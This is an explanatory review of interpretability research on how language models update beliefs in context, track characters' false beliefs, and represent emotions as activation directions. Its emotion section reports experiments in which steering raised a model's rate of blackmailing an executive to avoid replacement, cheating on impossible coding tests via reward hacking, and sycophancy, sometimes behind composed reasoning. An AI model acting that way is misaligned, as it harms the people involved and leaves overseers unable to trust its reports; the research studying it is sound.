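A trained language model can also adapt to a source that wasn't in its training data, using only the text in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights don't change, so any updating lasts only as long as the context.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. For a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, it would put about 68% of the probability between 400 and 600. A hundred numbers are too few to trace a smooth bell curve, so the model must have had some bias toward that shape before it read the list.

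The researchers then used a list of numbers whose mean jumped from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000, while the standard deviation stayed at 100. The model's predicted mean soon reached 700. Its predicted spread widened after the jump and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. During that time, the model's predictions resembled those of someone who has noticed the source has changed but isn't yet sure how.

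Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with a Bayesian observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging distribution. After 300 numbers from the new source, this observer would expect a mean of only

(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392

and a standard deviation of about 196. The model adapted much faster, so it is not an ideal Bayesian observer of this kind. But that doesn't make its response unreasonable. An observer who thought the source might change would also discount the older numbers, as the observer of the two-state machine does. When the mean switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to the later switches, which suggests that it had begun to pick up the pattern of switching.

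The activations for different means lie along a curve, so moving the model's activations in a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average for 700 takes them off it. In the same way, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on a circle of radius 1, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 from the centre. When straight-line steering brought the predicted mean to 500, the predicted spread was much too wide. Steering along the curve also moved the mean to 500 but kept the spread close to 100. A version that used probe directions instead of average activations also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

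*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) similarly reports that behaviour changes smoothly when steering follows the geometry of the activations, and that ignoring this geometry risks producing states that match no natural behaviour. Curvature also limits the use of a single probe. Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe that distinguishes a mean of 300 from one of 350 was less accurate on pairs of higher means. One direction may be enough for a distinction such as true or false, but not for a quantity that varies over a wide range.

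The model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the numbers occurred. Calibration is less than belief in the everyday sense, since someone who believes that a series averages 500 can usually say so, give a reason and use the belief to plan a bet.

### The path of a story

Stories don't come with a known distribution, so in *Stories in Space* Bigelow and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rate six emotions after each sentence and used the model's own ratings as the reference. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, and the sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down. Both changes reverse when he rescues them. The six ratings after each sentence form a point, and successive points trace a path.

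Each rating is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the model's probability p_i of answering with each one:

y = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 10 × p₁₀) / 10

This average does not show how uncertain the model is. A model certain to answer 5 and a model equally likely to answer 0 or 10 both score 0.5. The paths Bigelow and colleagues plot therefore show how the average moves, but not how the underlying distribution changes.

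They then checked whether the same information was present when the prompt didn't ask about emotions. They gave the model only the text of each story, recorded its activations at the end of every sentence, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from those activations. On new stories, the probes' typical error was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the activations must have contained most of the information behind the ratings.

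The ratings and activations also arranged the emotions in similar ways. When the researchers reduced each to a simple map, the distances between the six emotions on the two maps correlated at 0.92. For six concepts chosen to have no obvious structure, the correlation was still 0.71, so part of the agreement would probably appear for almost any concepts the model can rate.

Adding a vector for happiness to the activations moved a story's path towards the happy part of the map. But it was hard to change one emotion alone. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distance between two emotions on the map helped predict how much steering one would affect the other (correlation 0.65).

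### Whether learning from context is Bayesian

Examples in a prompt can act as evidence about how the model should behave. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. They describe the process with Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

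posterior odds = prior odds × P(examples | persona) / P(examples | usual behaviour)

Suppose the odds of the narcissistic persona start at 1 to 99 and each example doubles them. Its probability is 24% after five examples, 56% after seven and 84% after nine. Behaviour therefore changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. On this account, steering changes the prior odds, so a vector that multiplies them by eight would make the same change happen three examples earlier.

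In real models, each additional example adds less evidence than the one before. When adjusted for this, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over five personas. The formula describes the model's behaviour very well, but this isn't strong evidence that the network calculates these likelihoods, because other mechanisms that accumulate evidence could produce the same S-shaped curve.

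A stricter test uses the fact that Bayesian observers can't expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the two-state machine, the first symbol is a 1 with probability 0.55, which would raise the probability of high to 0.727. It is a 0 with probability 0.45, which would lower it to 0.222. The average of these, weighted by how likely each symbol is, equals the starting point:

0.55 × 0.727 + 0.45 × 0.222 ≈ 0.50

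A Bayesian observer's current confidence should equal the average confidence it expects to have after seeing more evidence. If that average were higher, the observer should already be more confident. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models break this rule on several simple tasks, and concluded that the models aren't Bayesian in general. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on that work and describes a way to make a model's predictions more stable.

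More capable models do better when researchers ask them to state their probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested updating with invented classes of proteins, so that models couldn't rely on facts from their training. A model had to use a series of experiments to work out which class a sample belonged to. Without written reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern models that reasoned before answering calculated the correct probabilities and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

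These results concern the probabilities a model reports. A model that writes a program to apply Bayes' rule doesn't need to do the calculation in its activations, so a correct answer is no evidence that its residual stream contains a matching belief state.

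## How language models keep track of what characters believe

A truth probe concerns what a model itself treats as true, but characters in stories can be mistaken. To continue a story sensibly when they are, a model needs information about both the facts and what each character believes. The vectors in this research capture how the model represents a fictional character's belief.

### Right answers and shortcuts

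The false-belief task tests whether someone can predict what a character will think or do when their belief no longer matches the facts. For example, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob, the owner, then moves it to Juniper Lane. Someone who tracks Alice's belief will predict that she will look for the truck on Elm Avenue, while someone who tracks only the truck's location will predict Juniper Lane.

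Language models have done well on standard false-belief tests for several years. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) list GPT-4's score as 98% on false-belief questions from BigToM, a collection of short stories with two-choice questions. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 each answered 60 questions about characters who saw only part of what happened without making a mistake.

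Researchers disagree about what these scores mean, because a model can often get the right answer without tracking anyone's beliefs. In one of Steele and colleagues' stories, Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna paint, so she should think the cup is blue. The small model Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came last. It was evidently relying in part on the most recent colour. Three models with 7 billion parameters did well regardless of the order.

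Models might also pass false-belief tests from memory. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, point out that false-belief stories are common in training text, so a model could have learned their usual plot. They also cite Sclar and colleagues (2025), who searched for stories that models get wrong. On those stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. However, a search for failures is bound to produce low scores. Both models also date from 2024, and adults fail some altered versions of the task too. Scores alone don't show how a model reaches its answers, so researchers have also studied its activations.

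### Separate probes for the character and the facts

Zhu and colleagues made an early attempt to find characters' beliefs in a language model's activations, using Mistral-7B and stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and labelled it for both whether it was true and whether Noor believed it. They trained a separate linear probe for each label on the output of every attention head at the last token.

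Noor's belief is harder to decode than the facts. Let o be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let s be 1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. Noor believes the statement whenever o × s = 1. If a head encoded only o and s, as two separate numbers, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Classifying all four requires activations in which the model has already combined o and s.

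Probes on many attention heads identified the facts accurately. Most probes did no better than guessing at Noor's belief, but those on some heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Those heads probably carried some combination of what had happened and what Noor had seen.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. One steering direction came from a probe that classified both labels at once, and it pointed towards false statements that the character believes. The table shows how often Mistral-7B answered correctly when the character's belief was true, when it was false, and how often it answered both versions of the same story correctly.

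| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Character believes the statement | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Statement is false | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Character believes it, but it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The original score of 33% was worse than guessing because the model tended to answer with the facts instead of what the character believed. Adding the direction for the character's belief alone made almost no difference. Adding the direction that contrasts the belief with the facts doubled the score on false beliefs but lowered the score on true ones by ten points.

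A bias towards outdated answers would also raise false-belief accuracy and lower true-belief accuracy, so the most informative column is the last one, the share of stories with both versions right. For Mistral-7B, this share rose from 31% to 58%, a real improvement. For DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of steering raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%, and the share with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mostly to have exchanged one kind of error for another in that model.

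*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 models, using the residual stream instead of single heads. Probes for the character's belief were right about 80% of the time with Llama-2-13B and about 60% with Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and chat raised the probes' accuracy by as much as 29 points. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes weren't simply fitting noise.

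Probes for the facts reached 95% accuracy even with a Pythia model of only 70 million parameters. A model that small can hardly follow a story, so its probe may have relied on something simpler, such as whether the statement named the milk mentioned last in the story.

Bortoletto and colleagues also altered the prompts in ways that didn't change what Noor believed at the end. They added ten random tokens, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, spelled out what Noor believed at the start, or inserted a statement from an unrelated story. Even changes irrelevant to the meaning could make the probes for the character's belief less accurate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, the representation of the facts was fairly stable by comparison.

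This result counts somewhat against the idea that a model keeps a character's belief in one fixed direction, since a few random tokens shouldn't disturb that direction much. The result may be due to the prompts in these probing experiments, which never asked what Noor believed. If a model works out a character's belief only when a question requires it, a probe on the story and a statement without a question may find an incomplete representation of the belief.

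### Swapping activations between stories

Researchers use interchange interventions to find out how a model uses its activations. They run the model on two texts, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and let that run finish. A hypothesis about what the activation represents predicts how the answer should change. Causal mediation analysis uses such swaps to measure how much each part of the network contributes to an answer.

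Researchers can also swap only part of an activation. They choose a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, and replace the activation's position along those directions:

h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_original

The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. If the original activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (−2, 5), and the subspace is the first coordinate, the patched activation is (−2, 1). If the model's answer then changes to the one from the source text, the first coordinate carried the relevant information.

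Unlike probes, swaps test whether the model uses the information. But when researchers search for the subspace that changes the answer most, they may find one that controls the output without being part of the model's normal computation. Good experiments therefore include predictions that such a subspace would be unlikely to satisfy by accident.

### How a model looks back

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses swaps to trace how the 80-layer Llama-3-70B answers questions about simple stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

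As the model processes the story, it assigns each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a vector that records whether it came first or second among items of its type. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each second. These IDs are present at the names of the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.

The model then links the items that belong together. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's ID and the cup's ID alongside the ID of coffee. It does the same at the word "beer" for Bob, the bottle and beer. The links are present in layers 33 to 38.

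When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the final token. Attention heads compare these copies with the ones stored in the story, find the match at "coffee", and bring back the ID "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The final token now has only a reference to the answer. Between layers 52 and 56, another lookback uses that reference to fetch the word "coffee".

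A small calculation shows how the matching could work. If "first" is (1, 0), "second" is (0, 1), and the character's ID comes before the object's, the question about Carla and the cup becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). The stored IDs are (1, 0, 1, 0) at "beer" and (0, 1, 0, 1) at "coffee". Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 0 for "beer" and 2 for "coffee". The standard attention formula divides these scores by 2, the square root of the number of coordinates, and turns the results into weights of 27% and 73%. If the question were about Carla and the bottle, both drinks would score 1 and get equal weights. The correct answer to that question is "unknown", since Carla never saw what Bob put in the bottle.

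The best evidence comes from copying an activation from one story into another. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the final token from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activation contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, so the activation could hardly have encoded Carla's belief about the cup. It makes sense if the activation meant "the first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

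Another lookback deals with what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer to what Bob believes the cup contains should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Researchers can produce the same change by copying activations from this version into one where Bob sees nothing. Copying the activations for the sentence about visibility works in layers 10 to 23, and copying those for the question and answer tokens works after layer 31. Between these ranges, they have to copy both. This fits the idea that the model stores one identifier in the sentence and a matching one in the question, since changing only one of them would break the match. The match may retrieve Carla's ordering ID, but this is less certain.

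Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Weaker models often failed the task. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, answered 31% of questions correctly when the story specified who could see whom. Even the three stronger models didn't consistently answer questions about such stories correctly when there were three characters.

These stories test less than the full false-belief task. Each character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so no one is mistaken. The prompt also includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so the model doesn't have to supply it. When the characters are unaware of each other, the question about Carla's belief has the same answer as a question about what she poured.

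BigToM does include characters with false beliefs. The researchers could repeat only some of their experiments on it, but they found signs of the same lookbacks in similar layers. However, the subspaces that carried the reference to the answer differed significantly between the two sets of stories, so the model apparently used different directions for the same task.

### A slot for the value and a router for the question

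Steele and colleagues studied stories in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They wanted to know whether the model stores the two colours differently or selects between them when it answers.

Researchers used gradient descent to find an eight-dimensional subspace, which they called a slot because it holds a value. Replacing the slot's value with the one from another text changed the model's answer about what the character Anna believed to the colour in that text. The same slot also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its original effect across the main models tested. A slot found using answers about reality likewise controlled answers about belief. The slot therefore holds the colour but doesn't mark it as believed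 or real.

The text either stated Anna's belief or left the model to infer it from what she saw. In the base models, which had no instruction training, a slot found with stated beliefs had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on inferred ones, and slots found with inferred beliefs transferred about as well to stated ones. In an instruction-trained Qwen model, however, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 47%.

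The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the question, in another subspace that Steele and colleagues call a router. They replaced the router's part of the activation with the same part from a text about a different object in a different colour, for example one stating that Ben believes a hat is green. The model normally completes the sentence "The cup is" with the real colour, red. After the swap, it answered "blue", the colour that Anna believes the cup to be, and not "green". This happened in every case. The swap changed which value the model used without bringing in the value from the other text.

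A corresponding router for reality had the opposite effect. The two routers were nearly at right angles, and using one in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect. Removing them also made the model's ordinary answers less accurate, which suggests that the model uses them. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

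In one model, a linear probe on the colour words could perfectly distinguish believed colours from real ones in layers 1 to 28. The information was probably present so early because words such as "believes" came just before the colour words. But the slot didn't depend on this information. Someone relying on the probe might have reported a belief direction at the colour word, although the swaps indicate that the selection happens elsewhere.

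The experiments used only a few sentence patterns and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One control also failed in the Qwen models. Inserting the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have made no difference, but it sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to slightly unnatural activations. The main result still appeared in three families of models, but the failed control is a reason to be careful about the details of the router.

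### Photographs and Python

A model with machinery specifically for beliefs shouldn't need it to answer questions about an outdated photograph. Sahin and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-14B. In the photograph version of the taco-truck story, someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. In a third version, a short Python program copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value as Alice keeps her old belief.

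Each version has a counterpart in which the information stays up to date. Alice watches Bob move the truck, the photographer takes the picture afterwards, or the program gives the same list a second name instead of copying it. Sahin and colleagues call the difference between the outdated and up-to-date versions "divergence".

They measured the effect of each attention head with a causal mediation score:

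s = (z′_new − z′_old) − (z_new − z_old)

Here z is the logit, the model's raw score for an answer, and z′ is that score after swapping one head's output. "Old" is the correct answer to the original prompt, and "new" is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap. Suppose the old answer, Elm Avenue, scores 10 and the new answer, Juniper Lane, scores 7. If the swap changes these scores to 9 and 8, s is (8 − 9) − (7 − 10) = 2.

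To isolate the divergence between belief and reality, the researchers paired stories with the same correct answer. In one, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice's knowledge. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. In both, she would go to Elm Avenue. If a head carries the information that Alice is up to date, copying its output from the second story into the first should make the model more likely to answer Juniper Lane, which isn't the correct answer to either story.

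The heads that did this were mainly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. Sahin and colleagues also paired stories that differed only in the correct answer, and found that a largely separate group of heads, in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer itself. The scores for the two kinds of change correlated at only 0.21 across all 1,920 heads.

They then changed divergence and the answer together. Suppose three heads score 4, 1 and 0 when only divergence changes, and 0, 1 and 5 when only the answer changes. If the effects add up, the heads should score 4, 2 and 5 when both change. The real scores correlated at 0.98 with such sums, compared with 0.81 for divergence alone and 0.72 for the answer alone. In Gemma-2-27B, the correlation with the sum was 0.99. This is good evidence that different heads handle divergence and the answer, with little need for a further group that handles the combination.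 Each score comes from swapping a single head, though, so the result doesn't show that the effects would still add up if many heads were swapped at once.

Mostly the same heads mattered for all three kinds of prompt. The divergence scores for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for Python. The same heads could still carry different information in each case, so the researchers steered 22 of them with directions from all three kinds of prompt. On belief stories, directions from photographs worked best, shifting the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 logits more than random directions did. The shift was 20.9 logits for directions from other belief prompts and 15.6 for directions from Python.

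A shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about a billion, so the slight lead for photographs hardly matters. It matters more that directions from stories without any believer worked about as well as belief directions, even though the belief directions had the advantage of being calculated from the test prompts. Transfer was less complete in other cases. Belief directions had 68% of the effect of photograph directions on photograph prompts, and 36% of the effect of Python directions on Python prompts. The three kinds of divergence therefore overlap but are not identical.

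Another possible explanation is that a head carries "first location" instead of "outdated", because the outdated answer in these stories is always the location mentioned first. The researchers used Python programs to vary the two separately. Similarity between the heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether a list was a copy (0.85) than with where the queried value appeared (at most 0.21). In a second set of programs, position fitted better than divergence, but the heads still affected the answer when position was held constant.

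That second set also showed that the heads responded to whether the list was a copy even when the value in question hadn't changed, which is like a person having an old belief that happens to still be correct. "Divergence" may therefore mean something like "use the separate record".

The signal seems to work partly by directing the later heads to one location or the other. When Sahin and colleagues added an averaged false-belief direction to true-belief stories just before the retrieval heads, those heads attended more to the old location. The model then gave some false-belief answers, and accuracy fell from 93% to 64%. A random direction lowered it only to 86%. Subtracting the false-belief direction from false-belief stories also redirected attention but didn't reliably remove the false-belief answers. Accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, about the same as with a random direction.

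### Whether this amounts to a belief vector

A dedicated vector for Alice's belief would need to encode that it is Alice's, that it is a belief, and that it places the truck on Elm Avenue. The swap experiments suggest that models store much of this information separately until a question requires them to combine it. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, information about the drink stays at the word for that drink, and ordering IDs link it to a character. In Steele and colleagues' stories, the model selects belief over reality at the question. A probe at the end of a prompt may therefore succeed because the model has just worked out the answer there, even if it has no lasting record of what the character believes.

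Zhu and colleagues' steering results are consistent with this account. Steering with the direction for "the character believes this" had no effect by itself, but steering with the direction for a belief that conflicts with the facts did. The second direction may have worked by making the model use the older information, although no one has checked whether it matches the divergence signal that Sahin and colleagues found.

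In all three accounts of the mechanism, finding the right record is separate from retrieving its contents. The accounts can also be combined. Sahin and colleagues propose that their divergence signal determines whether to use the old or the current value, and that a lookback then fetches it. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be close to the reference that starts a lookback, but they haven't tested whether it acts through the same attention heads.

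Studies of the selector disagree somewhat. Steele and colleagues found two nearly perpendicular routers, one for belief and one for reality, whereas Sahin and colleagues could shift answers in either direction by adding or reversing one set of vectors. This may be because the experiments made different comparisons. Steele and colleagues kept the story the same and changed whether the question was about belief or reality, while Sahin and colleagues always asked about the character's belief and changed whether it was up to date. Prakash and colleagues' finding that the relevant subspaces differ between two sets of belief stories is harder to reconcile with directions that transfer from photographs to beliefs. The subspaces were found to differ in Llama-3-70B, but the transfer was found in Qwen2.5-14B, so an experiment on the same model with both sets of stories would help.

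Models may still have computations specific to belief. Sahin and colleagues say that they found a general mechanism and did not rule out others, and in people one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. If models do have such computations, they are most likely in the step that infers what a character knows from what happened. A photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera, but Alice could learn about the truck by seeing it move, hearing from Bob or noticing an empty space. In one of Sahin and colleagues' stories, a character learns about a friend's new hair colour from a phone call. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter a character had seen, the inferred belief changed in about 99% of cases, so the models do perform this step, but the researchers did not find where it happens.

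If Alice and Carla have different outdated beliefs about the truck, a signal that means only "outdated" can't determine whose version to use. The same is true of beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In one instruction-trained Qwen model, Steele and colleagues found that these nested beliefs used the same slot as simple ones, with 90% transfer from simple to nested. In another Qwen model, a separate router selected the nested beliefs. Neither result has yet been repeated for beliefs specifically in a different family of models.

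## Emotions, desires and intentions as directions

Emotions also help predict what a character will do, since a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a direction representing each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They then tested whether those directions affect what the model does when it is working as an assistant instead of telling stories.

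### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers had Claude write 205,200 short stories, twelve for each emotion word on each of 100 topics, such as a traveller whose flight is delayed. They told it to convey the emotion through actions, sensations and dialogue, without using the emotion word or a direct synonym. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations in each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

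To get the vector for an emotion, they took the average for its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions:

v = m_emotion − m_all

If the average is (6, 3) for "afraid" and (4, 1) for all emotions, v is (2, 2). Some of this difference may have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the principal components that explained half of the variation there, and removed them from every emotion vector:

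v′ = v − Σ (v · p_k) p_k

Each p_k is one of the neutral components, scaled to length 1, and v · p_k is the position of v along it. If the only neutral component is (1, 0), the vector for "afraid" becomes (0, 2).

Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors could have captured its stock phrases for each emotion. To check this, the researchers wrote twelve messages that implied an emotion without naming it, and measured how active the vectors were just before the model replied. The "happy" vector was active for a parent whose daughter had taken her first steps, and the "desperate" vector for someone facing eviction after 18 months without work.

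Another check varied only the dose in a prompt where a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In a related example, the user felt great and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in late layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. Since the user is cheerful, this activation can't represent the user's fear. It is consistent with either an assessment of the danger or preparation for a worried reply.

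### Effects on choices and misconduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more active the "blissful" vector was when the model processed an activity, the higher the activity's score tended to be (correlation 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

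They then added emotion vectors to the activations at the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% of the time after losing 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well that vector had predicted preferences before steering.

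This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's stated preferences, but it is less clear how. The researchers added vectors half as long as a typical activation where the model was processing the description of the activity. Steering may therefore have changed the activity the model represented, for example from data formatting to blissful data formatting, rather than what the model favours.

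The tests of misconduct used much smaller vectors, about 5% of the length of a typical activation. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution can, but a shortcut passes the task's tests.

| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Used the shortcut |
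|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating, or reward hacking, rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model because the released version was too likely to recognise the test.

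General disruption probably doesn't explain these effects, because adding and subtracting the same vector changed behaviour in opposite directions. Valence alone doesn't explain them either, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. Adding a little of the anger vector increased blackmail, but with a lot of it the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

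Positive emotions also had drawbacks. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't, while subtracting them made it harsher. When one user claimed to paint future events, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with "loving" added it called the ability a "profound gift".

Steering didn't always show in the model's tone, so a reader couldn't reliably judge the model's state from its prose. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they added the "desperate" vector, it could cheat just as often while its written reasoning stayed composed.

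### Whose emotion the vectors follow

The vectors come from stories about fictional characters, but they also track the emotions of users and of the Assistant, the character Claude plays in conversation. During a user's message, they mostly reflect the user's emotion. At the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, they reflect the tone of what the model is about to write. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

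Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of Claude telling a story, in which the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to reflecting Claude's when the story ends. When a text described one person as calm and another as angry, a later reference to the calm person reactivated the "calm" vector. This resembles the lookbacks in false-belief stories, where the model retrieves information about a character when it is needed.

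The researchers also made separate vectors for the emotions of the current speaker and of the other person in the conversation. The two sets were almost at right angles to each other. But each set was much the same whether the speaker was the user, the Assistant or "Person 1", so the experiment found no special direction for the Assistant's own fear or joy.

People's emotions usually last longer than this. Someone who has just had terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting state using dialogues in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else. A probe identified the emotion 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing.

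The probe looked promising until the researchers ran it on ordinary documents. The passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion, so the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. This result doesn't rule out a lasting emotional state. The model could represent one in a way that a linear probe can't read, or use attention to reconstruct it from earlier text when it matters.

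The emotion vectors seem to come largely from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training as an assistant made the "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "playful" and "enthusiastic" vectors less active.

### How well the geometry replicates

The 171 vectors form a pattern similar to Russell's circle of emotions. Their first principal component accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first component correlates with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

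Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this especially surprising, because they expected that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show something similar. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) supports them on valence. Hollowell repeated the method with 205,200 new stories from Claude and Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model that had not been trained as an assistant. In the model's token embeddings, before any layer had taken context into account, the correlation with human ratings was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Two-thirds of the way through the model, the correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal.

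In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller open models with nine stories per emotion. The table gives correlations with human ratings. The last two rows show the best results from any layer and either of two sets of stories, so they look somewhat better than results from a single layer chosen in advance.

| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
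| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Valence replicates well, though not always at the same depth. In Apertus-8B, the correlation between valence and the first component was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked early, and with one set of stories it fell to almost nothing two layers later. The overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed between those layers, so the model probably still represented valence, but no longer along the first component.

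The evidence for arousal is weaker. Hollowell did not count it as replicated, because it appeared only in late layers and only with the full list of emotions. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, the result depended on which model wrote the stories. For both models tested, correlations were above 0.4 with stories by Gemma but no higher than 0.21 with stories by Apertus, perhaps because Gemma's stories varied more in intensity.

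A model may still contain information about arousal when its second component is weak, since principal components follow the largest variation, whatever its source. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined several components and recovered valence with a correlation of 0.97 and arousal with 0.87. However, they were predicting the models' own ratings of only 27 emotion words, and fitting several components to so few words makes high correlations easier to reach.

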